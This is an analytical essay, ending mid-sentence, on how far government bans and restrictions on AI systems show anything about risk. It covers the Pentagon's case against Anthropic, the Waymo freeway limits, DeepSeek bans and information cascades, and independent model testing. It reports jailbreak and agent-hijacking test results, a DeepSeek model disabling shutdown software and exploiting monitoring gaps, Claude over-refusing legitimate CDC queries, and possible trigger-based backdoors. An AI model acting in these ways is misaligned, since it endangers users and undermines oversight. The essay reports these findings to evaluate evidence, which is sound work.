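Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Someone who knew only the label would therefore have guessed that Anthropic was suspected of spying or sabotage.

The dispute was about contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, under a usage policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24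 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Within days several agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had cut off Claude or begun to. They were all carrying out the president's order, so their separate bans added almost nothing to the evidence about Claude.

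Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in San Francisco. The other law, from 2018, covers supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

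#### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law on 27 August. Her central finding was that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), is the most detailed public account of how a government came to restrict an AI developer.

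The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He dated the memo 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Pentagon rules require the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence.

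Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't interfere with its model during an operation, and the government didn't rebut it. Once the company hands over a finished model, it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. In his next court declaration, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't inspect.

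This concession matters more to ordinary readers than the ruling does, because they might well have taken a ban by the president, the Pentagon and several agencies as a warning about Claude itself. Six months later, the government's lawyers were not claiming that Claude was more dangerous than its competitors. Their only objection specific to Anthropic was that they couldn't trust the company.

Lin then had to decide whether the government would have acted the same way had Anthropic kept quiet. The government argued that it would have, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble and the measures came only after it refused the contract term. Lin thought the history suggested otherwise. The same restrictions had been in place for about two years. In that time the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months, given it a top-secret facility clearance, and signed an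 agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had risen.

#### Testing whether a stated fear is real

Lin also concluded that several government actions were inconsistent with officials' stated fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials met the company to discuss working together on Mythos, its new model,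 and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

People can apply this test without legal training. Someone who believes a supplier may sabotage its software doesn't usually ask for more of it, so continued buying is much more likely if the stated fear is not the real one. The test also works in other cases where officials restrict a product but keep using it.

The test can mislead, though. A phase-out period proves little. Hegseth allowed six months for the Pentagon to replace Claude, but US officials also phased out Kaspersky's software, which they really did distrust. Different agencies can also disagree in good faith, and an agency might accept a risk in a cyber-defence tool that it wouldn't accept in a weapon. (This can't explain the email, since Michael wrote both it and the memo.)

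More importantly, the test depends on which fear we are testing. If the Pentagon worried that contract limits might interfere with an operation, a better contract would solve the problem and negotiating one would make sense, but no contract would prevent secret sabotage. In court, the government said it was worried about sabotage, meaning a hidden change to the model regardless of what the contract allowed. The email is therefore good evidence against the fear of sabotage but hardly any evidence against the worry about contract limits, the worry that prevailed in Washington.

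#### The Washington ruling

On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, and that the president and the secretary should balance the competing risks. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

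Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the risk that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause important operations to fail. The concern has some basis, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who presumably had legitimate reasons to ask about diseases. Lin described the same incident but drew a milder conclusion, because Anthropic worked to fix the problem after hearing about it and nobody at the agency seemed to suspect malice.

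The majority had decided how far to defer well before September. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation. Unpredictability is a poor reason for singling out Claude, because all large language models are unpredictable. Distrust is specific to Anthropic, but it is circular as evidence for the public, because a ruling that upholds a decision on the grounds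 that officials distrust a company isn't a second, independent reason to distrust it.

The rulings conflict much more over the law and the officials' motives than over Claude. Neither court tested the model. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had enough support for its choice, which is a lower standard than finding that the choice was right. Lin found that officials had acted for a forbidden reason, which would have made the ban unlawful even if Claude had been a very bad model.

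Both rulings have critics. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that national security can't end judicial review, but he argued that a company can't expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. His institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the appeals ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court.

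The dispute isn't over. In early September, after Lin's ruling but before the one in Washington, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major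 cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in work that the 2018 law covers, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors.

Military planners can learn from this that Anthropic will hold to two limits even when the customer is the Pentagon. People who fear AI surveillance might reasonably trust the company more because it kept those limits at considerable cost, which makes its refusal what economists call a costly signal. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That figure is the company's own, however, and its stand also brought in some customers, judging by the rise in Claude downloads afterwards.

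In February the government restricted Anthropic because its models might refuse too much, and in June because a model refused too little. These reasons are compatible, since an army and an anonymous internet user are different customers. But because the two complaints are opposites, the number of bans is a poor measure of Anthropic's trustworthiness.

### Waymo's cars on California's freeways

California's restriction on Waymo is closer to what people expect of a safety ban. On 11 November 2026 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

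Waymo says that nobody crashed or got hurt. It also says its cars have been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported both the restriction and the figure in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), and a reader might wonder whether to trust the regulator's decision or the company's data.

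Both can be true, since the figure averages over every mile, while the restriction concerns a rare situation. Suppose Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary roads but are 50 times as dangerous as a human around closed-off roadworks. If one mile in 10,000 involves such a closure, they would still have about 81.5% fewer injury crashes overall, so the average would barely reflect the problem.

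The average would not have changed, because it counts injury crashes and the cars in the closure didn't injure anyone. If officials wait for a failure to show up in injury statistics, people will be hurt before they act. In this case, officials responded to near misses, which are much more common than crashes and so reveal a weakness sooner.

Waymo calculated the 82% figure itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Even so, for a passenger crossing San Francisco on city streets, 270 million miles are far better evidence about the risk of injury than a few freeway incidents. The incidents deserve more weight for a passenger about to join the freeway. They should also raise a little doubt about city driving, because a car that misreads a police roadblock at 60 miles an hour may also misread one on a city street at 20.

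The bar did not cover city streets, where Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. California officials had just investigated the company's failures, and they had shown with Cruise that they were willing to stop a whole fleet, but they stopped only part of this one. Their decision not to go further is better evidence of safety than inaction by a regulator that has never investigated.

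### What made a restriction informative

The Waymo restriction was the most informative when it was announced, because officials tied it to things the cars had done. Readers could see which roads it covered and decide whether it mattered to them. The Commerce Department's order also responded to a definite fault, but the public had to learn about it from the company and from anonymous briefings. The stated fault behind the Pentagon's designation kept changing, from interference during an operation to poisoned updates, while the judges in Washington relied largely on Claude's built-in refusals. When officials replace one reason with another after a challenge, readers have reason to suspect that the decision came first. The last reason may still be true, but it probably wasn't why they acted.

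Evidence that outsiders can check, such as DeepSeek's English-only privacy policy, matters more than a well-written reason for a restriction. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could match Fable 5 was harder to check, but the company named models that security researchers could try. The evidence about the Pentagon's decision came out only because Anthropic sued. Anthropic itself did not see the documents behind the formal determination until after it sued. A start-up without the money for a lawsuit would have kept the label, and the public would have learned nothing more. We should therefore expect to know most about restrictions on rich companies, and be slower to assume that an uncontested ban was sound.

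The condition for lifting a restriction may be the most useful clue, because it shows what officials want. South Korea let DeepSeek's app return after the company rewrote its privacy policy, so the ban was about privacy. Hegseth's condition was acceptance of "all lawful uses" by five o'clock on Friday. That was enough to show that the dispute was over terms, since signing a different contract doesn't make a dangerous product safe. The Commerce Department published no condition for Fable 5, and it's still unclear whether a company that had built the same classifier but promised the government nothing else would have got its model back.

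People also need to know whether other systems have the fault that led officials to restrict one. Otherwise, they can't tell how likely a safe system was to be restricted too. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who left Fable 5 in June over the reported bypass and switched to one of the other models Anthropic tested got a model that could do the same thing.

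## How governments copy one another's bans

Bans often come in clusters. In early 2025, at least seven governments restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in little more than two weeks. People will naturally worry more about a system banned by ten governments than one banned by a single government, but how much more they should worry depends on whether the ten decided independently.

### Why ten bans could be strong evidence

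The hopeful view rests on a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, about groups voting on a question with a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If each voter is right more often than not, and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% of the time in a group of 11. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right only 30% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 8% of the time.

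Dharmapala and McAdams apply the theorem to lawmaking in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law* (2003). Legislators hear from constituents, experts and companies, so each knows something about an activity's dangers. A vote pools what they know, and citizens who hear about the new law can infer that the activity is probably riskier than they thought. The law may then change what people do even where nobody enforces it. Someone might stop smoking near their children after the city bans smoking in bars, though the ban doesn't apply at home. A procurement ban could affect households in the same way. But legislators often vote with their party, so 300 votes may reflect only a few independent judgements.

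In *The Law of Other States* (2006), Posner and Sunstein set three conditions for one state to treat the laws of others as evidence. The other states' laws must reflect a judgement about the same question, the states must be similar enough for the answer to carry over, and each state must have judged independently. Bans on AI systems can fail any of these tests. Taiwan faces a military threat from China that Italy doesn't, so a Taiwanese ban on a Chinese chatbot is weaker evidence for Italians than a French ban would be. Independence is the hardest condition to check, because governments rarely admit to copying a ban.

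### How a run of bans can stop carrying information

Even when governments all act sensibly and honestly, they can fall into an information cascade, in which each one follows earlier decisions and ignores its own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) developed the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

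In Banerjee's example, people choose between two restaurants. They slightly favour restaurant A in advance, but 99 of 100 diners have private information that B is better. The one diner who heard that A is better happens to arrive first and goes into A. The next diner sees this, and it cancels out her own information, so she follows the initial preference for A. Everyone after her goes to A, and B stays empty although nearly everyone had reason to prefer it.

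To apply the model to regulators, suppose an AI system is equally likely to be risky or safe, and ten regulators consider it in turn. Each has private evidence, such as its own test result, that is correct 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them, and a regulator whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Regulator A has only its own evidence, so it bans the system if its test points to risk. Its ban has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 (70% / 30%), and everyone else can infer the test result from its decision.

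After seeing A's ban, regulator B bans the system if its own test also points to risk. If B's test points to safety, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and B tosses a coin. After a ban by A, B will ban 85% of risky systems (70% plus half of the other 30%) and 65% of safe ones (30% plus half of the other 70%). B's ban is then only 1.3 times as likely for a risky system as for a safe one, because B may have decided by coin toss.

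Regulator C sees two bans, which together put the odds that the system is risky at about 3.05 to 1. C's own test can raise or lower those odds only by a factor of 2.3, so even a result that points to safety leaves them at 1.3 to 1. C therefore bans the system whatever its test shows. Regulator D knows this, so it learns nothing from C's ban and is in the same position as C, as are the other six regulators.

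Ten bans in a row therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 3, the same as two bans. If the ten regulators had decided without seeing each other's decisions, the ratio would be 2.33 to the tenth power, or about 4,800.

| What the public sees | Likelihood ratio | Chance of risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One ban | 2.3 | 70% |
| Ten bans in sequence, each regulator seeing the earlier ones | 3 | 75% |
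| Ten bans that all rely on one report, which is right 90% of the time | 9 | 90% |
| Seven independent bans and three independent approvals | 30 | 97% |
| Ten independent bans | 4,800 | 99.98% |

If regulators watch each other, about one safe system in five would be banned ten times in a row, compared with one in 170,000 if they don't. Seven independent bans with three dissenters are much stronger evidence that a system is unsafe than ten copied bans, so disagreement between governments can be a good sign for people trying to learn from their decisions. Governments seldom announce that they looked into a product and found nothing wrong, so readers who count only the bans will overestimate the risk.

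Given what it knows, C makes its best guess by following A and B. But everyone who comes later is worse off, because nobody learns what C's test showed. With enough regulators, a herd like this settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, barely better than the 30% error rate of a single regulator.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. A regulator with a slightly better test, right 80% of the time, has evidence with a ratio of 4. If its test points to safety, it should approve the system whether two regulators have banned it or two hundred. Publishing a test result can also end a cascade. If C bans the system but publishes the test that pointed to safety, the ratio of the evidence that D can see falls to 1.3, and D's own test matters again. By contrast, canceling ten independent bans would take ten test results pointing to safety, each as good as a regulator's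 own. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch use this fragility to explain why fashions that look unanimous can reverse after a small piece of public news.

A cascade can also lead governments to do nothing. A regulator with a worrying test result may set it aside because no other country seems concerned. Governments don't copy every ban, either. No other country copied Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT.

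In some ways, real bans are more informative than the model implies. Anderson and Holt produced cascades among students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), but some students stuck with their own evidence when they should have followed the others. Weizsäcker, who pooled 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), found that people generally lean too much on their own information. If officials do the same, a run of bans contains somewhat more evidence than the model allows. Governments can also ask each other what a test showed, and the scope of a ban reveals more than a yes or no. However, a government may copy a ban to please an ally or to save the cost of an investigation, and then even the second ban could add no evidence.

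### When doubt becomes costly

In the cascade model, regulators say what they believe, but *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a process in which many people don't. Psychologists have found that people judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. In an availability cascade, a belief about a risk gains credibility because people keep repeating it, and each repetition makes it easier to recall. People without information of their own assume that so many others can't all be wrong. Some people who have doubts keep quiet to protect their reputations, because voicing those doubts would make them look careless or heartless.

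Kuran and Sunstein discuss Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them from dropping too early. In February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an environmental group's warning that Alar could give children cancer. Schools took apples off their menus, sales fell, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food crops. Kuran and Sunstein argue that people were far more afraid than the evidence justified. A head teacher who kept serving apples would have gained little by being right, but could have lost a great deal by appearing careless with children's health. However, the US Environmental Protection Agency was already moving to ban Alar, even though it thought the group had overestimated the danger.

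Ministers who decide whether civil servants may use a Chinese chatbot, like drug regulators, have more to fear from a leak than from a needless ban. One published test can stop an information cascade, but it may do little when officials are worried about their reputations, since they may already believe the test and not want to be the ones who mention it.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object to this way of thinking in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's later work on risk. They argue that people's fears often express their values, such as who should hold power over whom, and that experts shouldn't dismiss these fears as mistakes about probability. This is a fair point about DeepSeek. A Taiwanese citizen may object to the Chinese state having any access to official data, however unlikely misuse is, and a democratic government can reasonably act on that objection. Readers who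 share the value learn from a ban that the product conflicts with it, but they shouldn't read the ban as an estimate of how often the product causes harm.

### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. Its app and website send users' prompts to the company's servers in China. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models on their own machines without sending prompts to the company.

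Worries about Chinese servers apply to the app but not to a downloaded model, while a weakness in the model itself can affect both. Most of the early bans were about the app.

| Date | Government | Reason given | Evidence cited | Scope | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy | Breaches of privacy law | Privacy policy, company's reply, app-store check | Company's use of data from people in Italy | None known |
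| 31 January 2025 | Texas | Chinese Communist Party could harvest data | No test cited | State devices | None known |
| 31 January to 3 February 2025 | Taiwan | Leaks and transfers of data to China | No test cited | Public bodies | None known |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Unacceptable security risk | Threat analysis, unpublished | Federal government devices and systems | None known |
| 10 February 2025 | New York | Foreign surveillance and censorship | No test cited | State devices and networks | None known |
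| 11 February 2025 | Virginia | Chinese government could get users' data | Outside security studies | State devices and networks | None known |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea | Breaches of privacy law | Regulator's own inquiry | New downloads of the app | Lifted in April 2025 |
| July 2025 | Czech Republic | Company must cooperate with the Chinese state | Cyber agency's warning | State administration | None known |
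| December 2025 | US Congress | Company's identity | None needed under the law | Pentagon systems, including future models | None known |
| July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | "Multiple threat vectors", including servers in China | Recommendation of a federal council | Civilian agencies, including products built with DeepSeek | None known |

Only a few of these governments seem to have investigated the company themselves. Italy's authority questioned DeepSeek and found faults that anyone could check. South Korea's privacy regulator then found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts, without the users' consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, which owns TikTok. This wasn't in the Italian order. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the regulator later let the app return. Berlin's data-protection commissioner made her own inquiries and put demands to DeepSeek before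 asking Apple and Google, in June 2025, to remove the app from their German stores because it sent data to China unlawfully. Her view wasn't wholly independent of Italy's, as European authorities apply the same law and share information.

Texas announced its ban on DeepSeek together with bans on the Chinese social network RedNote and several share-trading apps. A chatbot and a share-trading app have little in common except their Chinese connections, so we can learn almost nothing about the chatbot from the announcement.

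Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* records that the order cited studies that had found several security flaws in the app, including unencrypted data transmission. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the order also applied to state contractors using state equipment and barred anyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks. Visitors could still use the app on their own phones over mobile data. In Georgia and Kansas, legislators proposed bans for state devices that would also cover other Chinese AI models. The published studies did not support bans this broad, since nobody had found the same flaws in every Chinese model.

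Australia's federal ban led the state of Victoria to adopt a slightly different one, exempting models that public bodies run on their own systems. Victoria's officials had evidently thought about why the app was a problem and saw that the reason didn't apply to those models. An edited copy like this is better evidence of independent judgement than an exact copy.

#### The Homeland Security order

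Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the Department of Homeland Security's order to 24 July 2026, about 18 months after the first bans. The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products at once and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems. The department acted under a different part of the 2018 supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

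The law sets out more of a process than a governor's announcement does. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes how the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group, takes referrals from inside and outside government, reviews public and secret information, and recommends whether to exclude a supplier. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. With its access to secret information, the council might have known things about DeepSeek that Virginia didn't, or it might have relied on the same newspaper stories as everyone else. Homeland Security's reference to a recommendation and "affiliated evidence" doesn't show which.

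The order stayed secret for 12 weeks, until 19 October, so it had no effect on what the public believed and no other government could publicly follow it. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that officials wrote in the notice that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the Chinese authorities could get access to company infrastructure and sensitive American data. The secrecy makes it somewhat less likely that officials acted for show. The timing of the announcement is harder to judge. It came a few weeks before a planned meeting between President Trump and President Xi, and days after Beijing had proposed limits on exporting advanced AI models.

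The order's reason doesn't match its scope very well. A federal agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server sends nothing to China, yet the order appears to bar this use too. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, read the order as covering both the company as a supplier and its models as a technology. They add that it's unclear what happens to models that others have adapted from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs, such as some of Nvidia's. "Multiple threat vectors" could include faults in the models themselves, which would justify the wider ban in a way that concern about servers in China can't.

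China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicising of trade and technology. She also promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies. In February 2025 the ministry had said in response to the early bans that China has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. This does not address the main worry, which is that a company could hand over data legally, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work.

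The accusation of mixed motives is harder to dismiss. American officials accuse DeepSeek of large-scale "distillation", training its models on the outputs of American ones, and Beijing rejects the charge. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were adopting them because they were cheap and performed well, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at that price. The report's first set of recommendations is about building one. The order is weaker evidence about security if competition was part of the reason for it.

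### Copying or shared evidence

Governments that ban a product in the same fortnight may be responding to the same evidence rather than copying each other. On 29 January 2025 the security company Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database of users' chat histories open to the internet. Two days later the networking company Cisco published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (Kassianik and Karbasi, 2025). The researchers had given DeepSeek's R1 model 50 harmful requests, disguised with a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), and it complied with all of them.

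When governments base their bans on the same evidence, a reader who counts the bans learns little more than if the governments had copied one another. If ten governments act on the same report, they are right or wrong together, and their bans are no stronger evidence than the report. But the report may be strong evidence, and anyone can read it, unlike a minister's private reasoning. Readers can also use it to compare systems. In Cisco's tests, Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, complied with 96% of the harmful requests, and governments didn't rush to ban it. So the jailbreak result, though true, probably wasn't why officials singled out DeepSeek.

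Governments' own past decisions explain more. Texas, Virginia, New York, Taiwan and Australia had all banned TikTok from government devices before DeepSeek became widely known. They had already decided that Chinese apps could expose official data to the Chinese state, and in 2025 they applied that policy to DeepSeek. They may be right about the danger, but someone who knew about the TikTok bans and knew that DeepSeek was Chinese could have predicted most of the DeepSeek bans without knowing how the product behaves. ChatGPT is American, which also explains why other governments did not copy Italy's order against it.

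### What tests of the models found

The best public evidence about DeepSeek's models, as opposed to its app, comes from CAISI. Its most recent published results for DeepSeek are in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese company's model that uses DeepSeek V4 Pro for comparison. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44%, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

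The same report covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, and an AI system acting on a user's behalf reads and follows them. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, and CAISI judged it probably more robust than other open-weight models. It did less well than the closed American models when CAISI's software kept generating new attacks.

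This result is a problem for bans based on nationality. The bills in Georgia and Kansas would have treated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models alike, although GLM-5.2 is considerably harder to hijack. But a model that is harder to hijack doesn't necessarily come from a safer supplier. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has an annex on links between Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. A government might sensibly refuse to buy from Z.ai while accepting that its model does well in security tests.

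In its earlier evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) tested ability and cost but not security. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro roughly matched models that were two months old. The two estimates differed mostly because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders can't easily train on, V4 Pro solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 79%. On a well-known mathematics competition, they solved 97% and 100%. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost across the seven ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

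The widely quoted security figures date from September 2025 and concern older models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. An American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance, but V4 Pro has since largely reversed that advantage.

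CAISI ran the downloaded weights of both the 2025 models and the later ones on its own servers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes. In its 2026 report, CAISI warns that tests of DeepSeek's hosted service might give different results, especially on security. Many of the bans therefore cover an app that CAISI didn't test, and were imposed because of data storage, which its tests couldn't examine.

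The comparison with American models isn't quite like for like, either. In the 2026 security tests, CAISI left on the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic put around their models, but tested the Chinese models without any. That is a fair comparison for someone who will use the models as supplied. But a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights can add its own filters, and a malicious user can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, including American ones. The jailbreak figure is therefore a weaker reason to avoid DeepSeek than the hijacking figure. Users jailbreak a model deliberately, whereas an attacker could hijack an AI agent that reads someone's email without that person doing anything wrong.

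### How far to trust the tester

CAISI has a stake in these results. President Trump's AI plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and when it released the 2025 findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The agency is now called CAISSI, and according to its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its mission includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Such an agency may prefer tests on which Chinese models do badly and be slower to publish one on which they do well.

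However, CAISI also published some findings that didn't suit the commerce secretary's message. It reported that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, and it acknowledged that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. CAISI also chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, which limits its ability to pick unflattering ones, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders can download the same weights and run the public tests, though not the private ones.

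Testers with different loyalties offer another check. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But during long tasks the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, followed a month later. Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no power to change or veto the findings. A tester who hopes for more work from DeepSeek still has a reason to be lenient, so DeepSeek's willingness to pay for the study is only mild evidence in its favour, and any criticism in the study deserves extra weight.

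When CAISI and a Chinese group find similar weaknesses in DeepSeek, we can be fairly confident that the weaknesses are real, because CAISI has no obvious reason to hide DeepSeek's faults and the Chinese group has no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Such agreement would be stronger evidence than another American state joining the ban. So far their findings overlap only loosely, because they tested different versions of DeepSeek for different failures. CAISI tested for hijacking, while the Chinese group tested shutdown and monitoring.

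The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, which would be a problem for all of these testers. That is possible in principle, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. But if officials think no test can clear a Chinese model, their bans can't depend on test results, so the public can't infer test results from them.

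The ten bans in the table contain three independent judgements about the app's handling of data, if we count Italy, South Korea and, generously, one of the security agencies. At the 70% accuracy from the earlier example, three independent judgements have a combined likelihood ratio of about 13, compared with 4,800 for ten. That is still a good reason to keep medical records and company secrets out of the app, particularly as anyone can read the Italian findings. The bans give a researcher who has downloaded the weights to a laptop hardly any reason to worry. The hijacking tests matter more if the researcher plans to let the model read their email.

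## How well approvals and certificates predict quality

In a few cases outside AI, researchers have checked whether certified products were any better, and sometimes they weren't. One well-known privacy seal was more common on untrustworthy websites than on trustworthy ones. Pollution auditors in an Indian state reported that 93% of factories met a limit on soot and dust, when most exceeded it. Economists have a fairly good idea of why this happens, and the same reasons apply to AI, where far fewer people have checked whether certified products are better.

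### When a certificate separates good from bad

In the standard signaling model, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer can't tell strong workers, worth 2 to the firm, from weak ones, worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful in this model, but each unit of it costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker half as much.

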